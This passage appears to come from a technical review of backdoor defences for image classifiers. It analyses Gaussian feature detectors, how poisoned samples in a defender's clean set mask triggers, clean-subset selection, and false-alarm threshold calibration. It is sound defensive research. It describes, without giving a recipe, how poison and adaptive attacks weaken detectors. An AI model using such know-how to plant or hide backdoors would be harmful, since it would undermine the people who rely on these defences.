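| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 66.54% | 87.05% | 20.5 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 87.08% | 88.29% | 1.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 87.10% | 87.90% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 82.75% | 15.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.12% | 90.80% | 2.7 |

Scaling gained about one point for two of the networks and more than 15 for two others. The 14 points lie within this range, so neither error is always larger.

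The largest gains may overstate the effect of scaling, because scaling also changes the relative strength of the regularisation. Kim and Yoon add a ridge term of 0.001 to the covariance both with and without scaling. Unit-length vectors have a total variance of at most 1, so ResNet-50's 2048 features have an average variance of at most 0.0005. The ridge term is at least twice that average, equivalent to a shrinkage weight of at least 0.67.

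The same ridge term has much less effect on the original features. About 5% of ResNet-50's activations are above 1.35, so the squared norm of the feature vector averages at least 180. Scaling the features therefore makes the ridge term well over 100 times stronger relative to their variances.

Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50 on the same five sets of foreign images, and scaling slightly raised its miss rate, from 49.5% to 52.0%. In Kim and Yoon's test, scaling lowered the ResNet-50's miss rate from 83.9% to 45.1%. The two teams took their trained networks from different sources, so the disagreement could come from the networks as well as from the ridge term.

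A better score can also make up for a poor Gaussian fit. Kim and Yoon observed that a normal image is close to one class mean and far from the others, while a foreign image's distances to the classes are more similar. They therefore added a term to the score for the variance of an image's distances across classes. This left the original features as non-Gaussian as before, but it raised the average AUC on ImageNet from 80.24% to 86.76%, close to the 87.75% they got from scaling alone. However, they chose the term's weight using a validation set that included foreign images, which a defender may not have.

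The two kinds of error interact because heavy tails make variances harder to estimate. The relative error of a variance estimated from $n$ samples is about $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, which gives an error of 26% with 30 samples. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, which doubles the error to 52%, so matching the Gaussian's accuracy takes four times as many samples.

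A defender can reasonably try both scaling and shrinkage without first finding out which error is larger, because neither needs extra samples.

### Giving each class its own covariance

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, try to correct part of the model error without paying the full price in estimation error. They first checked whether the covariances of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ by more than chance, using 128 directions of a vision transformer's features. They measured the distance between two covariance matrices as

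$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\log\lambda_i\right)^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. The distance is zero when the matrices are equal. The real classes were systematically further apart than sample covariances drawn from Gaussians with one common covariance.

Heavy tails could explain some of this, since they also make sample covariances differ more. But Linderman and colleagues also found that a class with larger than average variance in one direction tended to have larger variances in nearly all the others. This agrees with what Müller and Hein's deviation score suggests about SwinV2-B.

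Their model is a Dirichlet process mixture, which gives the probability that an input belongs to a class not seen before. Every class has its own covariance, but the model assumes that these covariances scatter around the pooled one. Apart from a small term for the class mean, the estimate for class $c$ is

$$\tilde\Sigma_c=\frac{(\nu_0-d-1)\,\hat\Sigma+n_c\hat\Sigma_c}{(\nu_0-d-1)+n_c}.$$

This shrinks each class's covariance estimate towards the pooled covariance instead of a multiple of the identity matrix. The constant $\nu_0$ acts like a number of additional samples, and an EM algorithm sets it according to how much the classes differ. The model also replaces each class's Gaussian with a multivariate t distribution, whose tails are heavier for classes with fewer samples, so the score accounts for estimation error.

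Two simpler versions rotate the features so that the pooled covariance is diagonal, then estimate only variances for each class. One of them adds a scale factor that raises or lowers all of a class's variances together. The table compares the three versions with the relative Mahalanobis distance. This common variant corrects the distance to the nearest class using the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the data. The columns give AUCs in percent for foreign images that resemble the normal ones and for those that don't.

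| Normal data | Images per class for each feature | Foreign images | Relative Mahalanobis | Full covariance per class | Variances per class | Variances and scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | Similar | 89.83 | 90.63 | 89.14 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | Dissimilar | 92.42 | 93.50 | 90.86 | 90.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | Similar | 80.17 | 79.22 | 79.22 | 78.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | Dissimilar | 82.97 | 81.20 | 82.88 | 79.29 |
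| ImageNet | 1.7 | Similar | 80.03 | 70.66 | 80.60 | 80.98 |
| ImageNet | 1.7 | Dissimilar | 92.59 | 86.31 | 90.85 | 90.72 |

Full covariances helped only on CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten images per feature, and the largest gain in the table was about one point. On ImageNet, they lowered scores by six to nine points. This would be expected if estimation error outweighed the benefit of a more realistic model, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

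Linderman and colleagues varied the number of samples per class only on artificial data with two features. Their model clearly beat separately estimated covariances when each class had few points, and its lead shrank as the number grew. Their standard setting was 20 points per class, or ten per feature. A defender with 30 images per class and 512 features has about 0.06 images per feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

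### Adjusting the covariance for each input

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce masking caused by a few odd training images rather than by poison. The method scales all features to unit length and adjusts the shared covariance $\Sigma$ for each new input. It replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma-hh^\top$, where $h$ is the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions, and then computes the distance to the nearest class mean.

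The purpose is to make the distance more sensitive along $h$. A standard formula for the inverse gives

$$(\Sigma-hh^\top)^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}-\frac{\Sigma^{-1}hh^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{p-1},\qquad p=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h .$$

The distance becomes more sensitive when $p$ is below 1. But Guo and colleagues found values of $p$ far above 1 on ImageNet, and at those values the adjustment shortens every distance, so it can help only by shortening some inputs' distances more than others'. In their CIFAR-100 example, the adjusted scores were less spread out and overlapped less with the scores of foreign images.

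The method achieved an average AUC of 88.69% over four ImageNet networks, compared with 83.62% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Part of that gain comes from scaling the features to unit length. When the Mahalanobis distance also used scaled features, the method still raised the AUC from 92.51% to 94.27% with a vision transformer and from 82.49% to 87.43% with ResNet-50.

Adjusting the covariance accounts for only part of these gains. With the transformer, the adjustment alone reached only 92.65%, and most of the improvement came when Guo and colleagues replaced the overall covariance with the within-class covariance. With ResNet-50, the improvement came from limiting the adjustment to low-variance directions. Their main experiments vary the network, the dataset and the number of low-variance directions, but not the number of training samples.

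### An experiment that would separate the errors

Talur and colleagues varied the sample size and the estimator, while Müller and Hein compared scaled and unscaled features at full sample size. An experiment that combined the two designs on the same networks could measure both the error from too few samples and the error from non-Gaussian features. It should include networks with a poor Gaussian fit, such as SwinV2-B, and a good one, such as the augreg ViT-B. For each network, the experimenters would estimate the covariance from, say, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images and from the full training set, with and without scaling the features to unit length. They would use a diagonal covariance, a shrunk covariance and, where it has an inverse, the sample covariance.

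For a fair comparison, the shrinkage has to be relative to the average variance, because a fixed ridge term would again favour the scaled features. The class means should at first come from the full training set, so that only the covariance estimate changes with the sample size. A second run could then estimate the means from the small samples too.

The most informative addition would be a control in which the Gaussian model is true. The experimenters would keep the real foreign images but replace the clean features with artificial ones drawn from the Gaussians fitted to the full training set. Any loss in detection performance at small $n$ would then come only from estimation error. The difference in performance between real and artificial clean features at the same $n$ would be the loss caused by the wrong model, including any extra estimation error from heavy tails.

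If estimation error dominates at 300 images, detection will be about equally poor with real and artificial features, and both will improve steeply as images are added. If model error dominates, detection will already be much worse with the real features at 300 images, and adding more will not remove the difference. Scaling might help most when samples are scarce, because it makes the tails lighter and the variances easier to estimate.

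## How a backdoor defender's needs differ from those of out-of-distribution detection

Gaussian feature models come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and Ma and colleagues doubt that these models transfer to backdoor detection. They regard a poisoned input as a kind of OOD input, but argue that a backdoor defender needs a different kind of statistical robustness because the defender has little clean data, can't be sure that it is clean, and faces anomalies that a Gaussian describes badly. Only the doubt about whether the data is clean is specific to settings with an adversary.

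### The amount of clean data

OOD benchmarks usually provide plenty of normal data, but in practice OOD detection can have as little data to work with as backdoor detection. For example, Talur and colleagues' chatbots had to recognise OOD requests after seeing as few as 15 example sentences.

Backdoor defences tend to assume small clean sets. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that most defences that need clean data use fewer than 1,000 samples. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses 50 clean samples per class to choose between candidate models, and on a sentiment dataset it still chose well with 20. But a small sample causes the same errors in a covariance matrix in backdoor detection as in out-of-distribution detection, and shrinkage and pooling reduce those errors in both.

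The tasks differ more in how easily the sample can grow. A company with a new chatbot can add ordinary requests to its data as they come in, but a backdoor defender who does this may be adding triggered inputs.

### Whether a Gaussian suits the anomalies

Ma and colleagues argue that Gaussians model OOD inputs well but poisoned inputs badly, because triggers are complex and diverse. This is a fair objection to SCAn, which also models the attack images. It doesn't apply to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which models only the normal data and requires no assumption about the anomalies. Diversity also doesn't distinguish poisoned inputs from OOD inputs, which are diverse too.

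The evidence that the two tasks differ is also weak. Ma and colleagues cite an OOD paper by Zisselman and Tamar both for the success of Gaussian models in OOD detection and for the observation that network features need not be Gaussian. Both can be true, since a distance based on a Gaussian can rank inputs well even when the Gaussian fits the features poorly, but then non-Gaussian features are a problem for both tasks.

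In backdoor detection, an attacker chooses the anomalies, whereas out-of-distribution inputs such as photographs of house numbers aren't designed to resemble a network's features for cats. An attacker who controls training can bring poisoned features closer to clean ones, which would hurt any detector that uses those features, whether or not it fits a Gaussian.

### How poison gets into a clean set

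A defender whose data all come from untrusted sources has to draw the clean set from a pool that may contain poisoned images. The probability that 30 randomly chosen images are all clean is 0.74 if 1% of the pool is poisoned and 0.04 if 10% is poisoned.

The second case is more common than it sounds, because most attacks put all their poisoned images in one class. If 1% of CIFAR-10's training images are poisoned, about 9% of the images in the target class are poisoned, so a random sample of thirty images from that class is entirely clean only about 6% of the time.

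Smaller sets are more likely to contain no poisoned images, but one that does get in matters more. In a set of 8, a single poisoned image is 12.5% of the data. If the 8 images come from a pool that is 10% poisoned, the set contains at least one poisoned image 57% of the time and at least two (25% of the set) 19% of the time.

A defender could simply have people check the images. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 experts from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poisoned by a different attack, and gave each version to three experts. The experts saw each image with its label and marked it as clean or poisoned.

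When the attack changed both image and label, the experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. When it changed only the image and kept a correct label, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, inspection reduces the share of poisoned images from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change labels, but only to about 9.5% for attacks that don't. The probability that thirty images that passed inspection are all clean would then be 0.67 if the attack changes labels and 0.05 if it doesn't. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better with larger ones.

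### Masking

Poison in the clean set teaches the detector that triggered inputs are normal. For a Gaussian model, this is the same masking effect as in a poisoned training set. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the fitting samples sits at a single point, $\delta$ clean standard deviations from a clean mean of 0. The estimated mean is then $\varepsilon\delta$ and the estimated variance is $(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$. The squared distance of the poisoned point along that direction is

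$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2}{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2}{1+\varepsilon\delta^2}\;<\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

By the same limit as before, the squared distance cannot exceed 5 if a sixth of the fitting samples are poisoned. The table gives the values for a set of 30 samples.

| Poisoned images among 30 | Squared distance at seven standard deviations | Limit at any distance |
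|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | none |
| 1 | 18.0 | 29 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 14 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Even a defender who tested only the right direction would fail once a few images were poisoned. With four poisoned images among 30, the limit on the squared distance is 6.5, just below the 6.6 threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs. A detector that adds up many directions fails with fewer poisoned images, because the squared distances of clean inputs vary more. With only 20 features, their standard deviation is already 6.3.

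Clean sets for OOD detection also contain odd images, such as mislabelled ones, that inflate the variance estimates. But these accidental errors usually shift features in different directions, and a new OOD image is unlikely to share a direction with any of them. The poisoned images in a defender's clean set come from the same attack as the inputs the detector has to catch, so they inflate the variance in the direction that separates those inputs from clean ones, where it harms detection most.

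Medians resist this much better. Suppose five of 30 values of a Gaussian feature are poisoned and larger than all the clean ones. The median rises by about 0.25 clean standard deviations, and the MAD grows from 0.67 to 0.87. The upper edge of Beatrix's band of ten MADs moves from 6.7 to 8.9 standard deviations. A value shifted seven standard deviations by a trigger now falls inside the band, but one shifted by 20 is still far outside.

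A band of ten standard deviations would fail if even one image in the sample were poisoned, because by the formula above, an input that matches that image can be at most $\sqrt{29}\approx5.4$ estimated standard deviations from the mean, however extreme its value.

### Detectors fitted to contaminated clean sets

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn with poisoned images making up 1% to 25% of each class in the clean set. It still identified the infected class at 17%. Beatrix's limit of five poisoned images among 30, which Ma and colleagues give as 16%, comes from a similar test.

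These limits are almost the same, although SCAn uses an ordinary covariance and Beatrix uses medians. The two tests involved different attacks, and both looked for infected classes. A contaminated clean set may do more damage when the task is to flag single inputs. Still, the results don't support the idea that a Gaussian method must be more fragile than one based on medians.

Pooling probably explains SCAn's tolerance. In the earlier traffic-sign example, where the two groups were seven standard deviations apart, $J_c$ was about 20,800. If 17% of the supposedly clean images for the target class are poisoned, they add about 6.9 to that class's variance in the trigger's direction. Averaging over 43 classes reduces the increase in the pooled variance to 0.16, so $J_c$ falls only to about 17,900.

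If the poison displaced every class in the same direction, this dilution would not occur, and $J_c$ would fall to about 2,600, not far above the 2,000 of an uninfected class. Tang and colleagues poisoned every class, but triggered images tend to cluster together while the class centres lie apart, so the displacements would point in different directions.

The clearest evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim comes from the OOD detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019), which uses almost the same features as Beatrix. The detector computes Gram matrices of orders 1 to 10 at every layer of the network. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry over all the training images that the network assigns to that class. It scores a new image by adding up the image's deviations from these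 ranges, as Beatrix does with its bands.

One poisoned image can set the edge of a range. In the earlier example of Beatrix's score, a value of 45 lay well above a band that ended at 30. If a trigger causes that value and one of the 30 supposedly clean images contains the trigger, Sastry and Oore's range extends to 45 and the deviation drops to 0, while Beatrix's band around the median hardly moves. Ma and colleagues found Beatrix much more robust than Sastry and Oore's detector when they contaminated the clean data. The two detectors also differ in their orders and layers, but the use of extremes is enough to explain the result.

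Recording the extremes is reasonable when the training data is trusted, but it takes a lot of data. A new clean value falls outside the range of 30 earlier ones 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.04% for 5,000.

Defences that train a network on the clean set can be far more fragile. Zeng and colleagues added poisoned or mislabelled samples to the clean sets of five defences, none of which fits a Gaussian to features.

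| Defence | What it does | Measure | Clean set pure | Clean set impure | Bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisoned images from their frequency patterns | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Recognises backdoored networks | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor | Attack success afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
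| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor | Attack success afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Trains on mislabelled data | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector worse than guessing. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both remove a backdoor by adding a reconstructed trigger to some of the clean images and retraining the network to label them correctly. If the clean set contains poisoned images, retraining on them restores the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images than Neural Cleanse because it adds the trigger to fewer clean images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them.

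SCAn and Beatrix tolerate a lot of contamination compared with most of these defences. This is probably because a network can learn a trigger from very few examples, whereas a pooled covariance or a median depends on the bulk of the samples.

### Picking a clean subset out of poisoned data

A defender with a large poisoned dataset needs only a small part of it for the clean set, and can throw away any sample that looks doubtful. This is a different problem from finding all the poison, because accepting poisoned samples does far more harm than rejecting clean ones.

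Ordinary outlier scores are not good enough for selecting clean samples. Zeng and colleagues used several existing scores to pick the 100 least suspicious images in each CIFAR-10 class. The selection made with the spectral signatures score contained between 0.2 and 1.7 times as much poison as a random selection, depending on the attack.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data predicts the labels of poisoned samples badly. It looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so the method works with weights:

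1. It trains a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. In a second pass, a small network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. The classifier learns from the weighted samples, and the weighting network learns to maximise the loss on samples with low weights.
3. It repeats the training with different random seeds and applies each resulting pair of networks to a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of the dataset.
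4. It averages the weights and keeps the samples with the highest weights in each class.

The method assumes that most samples are clean. In tests of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% to 33% of the target class, the 1,000 images it selected never included a poisoned one. The selected images were also all clean when the attacker knew the method and added noise to the poison to raise its weights. With larger selections, the results depended on the attack, and Zeng and colleagues consider the method reliable for selections of up to about 5% of the dataset.

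The selected images worked as well as truly clean ones in the defences that Zeng and colleagues tried. For example, after I-BAU was applied with the selected images, a sticker-type attack on traffic signs had a success rate of 10.7%, compared with 12.6% using truly clean images and 96.6% using images drawn at random from the poisoned data.

A Gaussian detector would benefit just as much from the larger sample. A thousand selected images are enough to make the pooled covariance of 512 features invertible, whereas the 300 trusted images in Ma and colleagues' setting are not.

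However, selected images are not a random sample of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the images they select are unusually consistent, since an image must keep a high weight under random changes to be selected. A covariance estimated from them would then be too small. As an extreme example, if the selection kept only the central half of a Gaussian class along some direction, the estimated variance in that direction would be 0.14 times the true value, and squared distances along it would be seven times too large. None of the defences in their experiments would reveal this error.

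Other selection rules could distort the covariance in the opposite direction. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) keep the samples a network stays uncertain about during training, because networks usually become confident about poisoned samples quickly. Measuring uncertainty at a single point late in training was unreliable and often let in many poisoned samples. Adding it up over many passes let in almost none from a CIFAR-10 dataset that was 5% poisoned, although subtler attacks required an extra step that makes the network less certain about samples that are already hard to classify.

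Images that are hard for a network probably vary more than typical ones, so a covariance estimated from them could be too large. Zhao and Wressnegger also avoid choosing equally many samples from each class, because that would bring in more poisoned samples from the target class. A defender could therefore have few images of the target class, which matters most, and this is a bigger problem for class medians than for a pooled covariance.

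*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* relies on an outside model instead. It keeps an image if the label is plausible according to CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions, and the suspect network's loss on the image is not unusually low. The CLIP test tends to remove poisoned images with wrong labels, while the loss test tends to remove those with correct labels. The full defence, which also retrains the network, reduced attack success to 0.7% even with a version of CLIP that classified only 7.5% of images correctly. The outside model can apparently be inaccurate as long as its mistakes are mostly unrelated to the trigger.

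### Why stability and robustness are separate problems

Shrinkage stabilizes a covariance estimate, but it treats every sample as genuine, so it retains much of the variance that poison adds. With a shrinkage weight of 0.5 and a sixth of the samples at one distant point, the limit on the squared distance in that direction rises only from 5 to about 10. This is small compared with the spread of clean inputs' squared distances, which have a standard deviation of more than 60 when there are 512 features of equal variance.

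Shrinkage gives some protection when the poisoned images vary as much as clean ones in every direction except the one they share, because 30 samples then give only a rough estimate of that shared direction. If five of the 30 images were poisoned, a trigger seven standard deviations away would still contribute about half as much to the score as it would if all 30 were clean.

Robust estimators have the opposite weakness. They depend on identifying which samples are suspect, and the Mahalanobis distance can't do this when there are fewer samples than features. Thirty samples of 512 features span 29 dimensions, so with the pseudo-inverse their squared distances from the mean average 29. Since 29 is also the maximum for any fitting sample, all thirty must be at exactly the same distance, whether or not they carry a trigger.

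A method that is both stable and robust needs one assumption to make up for the missing samples and another to identify the poison. Beatrix assumes that a trigger drastically changes individual Gram matrix entries and that most of the 30 images are clean.

Pooling the covariance across classes helps if all ten CIFAR-10 classes vary in the same way and the attacker has poisoned only one class's supposedly clean images. The shared covariance then contains a tenth of the extra variance that the class's own covariance would. With five of that class's 30 images poisoned, the masking limit rises from 5 to 50. The defender still has to shrink the covariance, and the advantage disappears if the same trigger shifts the images of every class in the same direction.

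## Setting an alarm threshold from few clean samples

A detector that ranks triggered inputs above clean ones still needs a threshold, which the defender also has to estimate from clean samples. The AUC does not reflect errors in this estimate. If all new inputs scored twice as high as the defender expected, the AUC would be unchanged, but the detector might flag every clean input.

Yu (2026) reports an extreme case in *InstantForget*. SCALE-UP, a backdoor detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when pixel values are multiplied, had an average AUC of 0.840 but caught no triggered images at a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean images. So many clean images had the highest possible score that no input could exceed the threshold.

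The AUC is an estimate from a finite sample. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, lowered published AUCs enough to be 99% sure that the false-positive rates behind them were not underestimated. The AUCs usually fell by one or two points, which is more than the gap between many competing detectors.

### Why the fitting samples cannot set the threshold

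The simplest threshold would be the 95th percentile of the fitting samples' scores. With 100 Gaussian features and 200 samples, this threshold is a squared distance of about 116. New clean inputs get much larger distances than the fitting samples, so it would flag more than 99% of them.

Regularisation does not solve this. Suppose the mean is known and the covariance has a fixed ridge term. If a sample has squared distance $h$ when left out of the fit, including it among the $n$ fitting samples reduces its squared distance to about

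$$\frac{h}{1+h/n}.$$

With 100 fitting samples, a squared distance of 400 shrinks to 80, and no fitting sample can reach 100 however unusual it is.

### Thresholds from a theoretical distribution

If the features are Gaussian, the F distribution gives the right threshold, and the defender can use every sample for fitting. This works only when there are more samples than features and the covariance estimate is unregularised. The chi-square threshold that Rippel and colleagues used also requires a nearly exact covariance estimate.

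Both are sensitive to the Gaussian assumption. In the earlier example of clean images whose 1024 features vary in scale by 10%, a chi-square threshold meant to flag 5% of the images would flag about a third, even with the exact covariance.

*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) rejects the chi-square threshold because the variables in its data are far from Gaussian. One of its alternatives fits a distribution to only the highest scores and extrapolates from them. This is hard with few samples because the top 5% of 200 scores contains only ten.

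### Held-out samples and the rank argument

A safer method is to fit the detector on some of the clean samples and set the threshold with the others, called the calibration samples. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error guarantees from ranks, turns the score $s$ of a new input into a p-value. With $m$ calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, it is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{m+1},$$

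and the detector flags the input if $p$ is at most the target rate $\alpha$.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. Once the fit is fixed, the same function scores the calibration samples and a new clean input. If they also come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so it falls among the top $k$ with probability $k/(m+1)$, whether or not the features are Gaussian. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) stress in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the guarantee requires separate samples for fitting and calibration.

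With $m$ calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1% needs at least 99 samples and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the detector never raises an alarm. Low targets matter when triggers are rare. If 10 of 10,010 inputs carry a trigger, a detector that catches 90% of them at an FPR of 1% raises about 109 alarms, 100 of which are false.

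The rank argument controls only the average FPR over calibration sets, while a defender has just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the realised FPR varies from set to set. If the scores have no ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $m+1-k$, where $k$ is $(m+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 99 calibration samples and a target of 1%, $k=1$, and the probability that the realised FPR exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^{99}$. This equals 5% at $x\approx0.03$, so one defender in twenty would get an FPR above about 3%.

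Novello and colleagues checked the Beta distribution with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the realised rates matched it closely.

If the threshold is set from $m$ clean calibration samples to give a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the relative spread of the realised rate is about $1/\sqrt{m\alpha}$, where $m\alpha$ is the expected number of calibration samples above the threshold. Even with 1,600 samples, a 1% target leaves only 16 above the threshold, which gives a relative spread of about 25%.

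### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound

Yu uses a different guarantee, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It limits how far the distribution of $m$ sampled scores can be from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{FPR}\le \alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The table compares this with the exact Beta distribution for a target of 5%. Both limits hold with 95% confidence.

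| Calibration samples | Limit from DKW | Limit from the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 36.2% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.3% | 6.2% |

The DKW limit is looser than the Beta limit because it covers every threshold at once and adds the same margin to all of them. With 99 samples and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, DKW gives a limit of 14.6%, compared with 3% from the Beta distribution. A defender who fixes the target in advance can use the Beta limit.

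Choosing the threshold after seeing the results requires a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, and some such bounds are better than DKW. With 1,000 calibration samples and 90% confidence, one correction from Bates and colleagues raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, whereas DKW would raise it to about 0.040.

### Repeated splits

Holding out samples is expensive when there are only 30 per class. In Beatrix, Ma and colleagues therefore reuse them:

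1. They randomly set aside a share $1/T$ of the clean images and compute the medians and MADs from the rest.
2. They score the images they set aside.
3. They repeat this $T$ times and pool the scores.
4. They set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the pooled scores, such as the 95th.

Ma and colleagues call this bootstrapping, although it is closer to cross-validation. With 30 images and $T=10$, each round fits on 27 images and scores the other three. If the rounds draw their images independently, about 35% of the images are never scored, so the 30 pooled scores come from about 20 different images. Dividing the images into ten fixed groups would score each image once.

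Repeating the estimate cannot make 30 images enough to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Pooling the scores from ten classes of 30 images gives 300 scores, but the threshold then controls the average false positive rate across classes, and some may have a much higher rate than others.

Repeated splitting also loses the exact guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, explain that the scores come from detectors fitted to overlapping subsets of the data, and that each calibration sample helps fit the detectors that score the others, while a new input does not. This breaks the symmetry that the rank argument requires.

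If the defender then refits the detector on all the samples, its scores will differ from those used to set the threshold. The difference can be large for a Mahalanobis distance. With 100 features and 200 samples, ten-fold splitting sets the threshold using fits on 180 samples, which give distances about 13% larger than the final fit does. The final detector would have an FPR of about 1% instead of 5%, and it would catch about 36% instead of 64% of anomalies seven standard deviations from the mean.

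Leaving out one sample at a time nearly removes this difference. Another solution is to keep all the partial fits and compare each calibration sample with the new input under the same fit. Medians change less than an inverse covariance when a few samples are missing, so the difference should affect Beatrix less.

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared leave-one-out with a single split on small tabular datasets. They set the thresholds so that, on average, at most 10% of alarms should be false. On a dataset of 223 observations, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 7% of outliers with a single split and 60% with leave-one-out. On a dataset of 683 observations, it caught 35% and 77%. Across three detectors and eight datasets, they found only one clear violation of the 10% limit, in which 18.9% of alarms were false. These results are encouraging, but none of the datasets had more than 166 features.

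### InstantForget

Yu's InstantForget defends a backdoored image classifier without changing its weights. It fits one Gaussian, with a ridge term, to the 512 features of 2,000 clean images from all classes, and uses held-out clean images to set a threshold with a target false positive rate of 10%. When an input exceeds the threshold, the method replaces the input's features with the average clean features of all classes except the attacker's target, so the defender must already know the target class.

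Yu tested it on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: a small patch, a blended pattern, a wave pattern and WaNet's image warping. On average it flagged 9.5% of clean images and 92.6% of triggered ones, with an AUC of 0.981. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 7.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 95.4% to 89.2%. WaNet was the hardest attack, with 72.2% of triggered images flagged and an attack success rate of 27.7%.

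The threshold came only from clean images, but Yu used triggered images, which a defender normally doesn't have, to choose the 10% target, the number of fitting images and the strength of the correction. The choice of target matters because the blended and wave patterns were fully detectable at an FPR of about 3%, while WaNet required a rate near 10%.

### Dividing 200 clean samples

Suppose a defender has 200 clean samples, 50 Gaussian features and a target FPR of 5%. The table gives approximate detection rates for anomalies centred six standard deviations from the clean mean. If the defender knew the true mean and covariance, the detection rate would be about 88%.

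| Samples for fitting | Samples for calibration | FPR exceeded in one case out of twenty | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 19 | 14.6% | 68% |
| 141 | 59 | 10.3% | 69% |
| 101 | 99 | 9.0% | 59% |
| 200 | 200, by leave-one-out | No exact guarantee | 77% |

With 19 calibration samples, the threshold is the highest of their scores. This maximum varies so much that the larger fitting set gives no advantage over the 141/59 split. Moving another 40 samples from fitting to calibration lowers the FPR limit by only about one point and detection by ten. The 141/59 split is therefore the most sensible of the three for this target. A defender who can accept an approximate FPR can detect more with leave-one-out.

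A target false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 of the 200 clean samples for calibration. That leaves at most 101 for fitting, and the detection rate falls to about 28%.

The best split between fitting and calibration samples also depends on the number of features. With 50 features, cutting the fitting set from 181 to 101 samples lowers the factor $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which measures how much of an anomaly's separation remains, from 0.85 to 0.71. With 10 features, it falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, so a defender who has reduced the features to 10 can set aside a large calibration set.

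With 512 features the defender has to regularise the covariance, and these formulas no longer give the detection rate. The limits on the FPR still apply, because they depend only on the calibration samples. For example, the limit is 8.9% for Hu and colleagues' detector DUP with 200 clean texts split equally and a target FPR of 5%.

### What the guarantees do not cover

A guarantee on the FPR does not ensure that a detector catches triggered inputs, as Yu points out. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it. InstantForget performed close to random on VGG16-BN, one of eight network architectures that Yu tried, flagging about the intended 10% of clean images and only 10.1% of triggered ones. On EfficientNet-B0, it flagged 27.2% of triggered images.

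Flagging a triggered input may not be enough to stop the attack. When Yu trained backdoored networks to keep triggered features close to the clean average, the detector still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time because replacing the features no longer changed the prediction.

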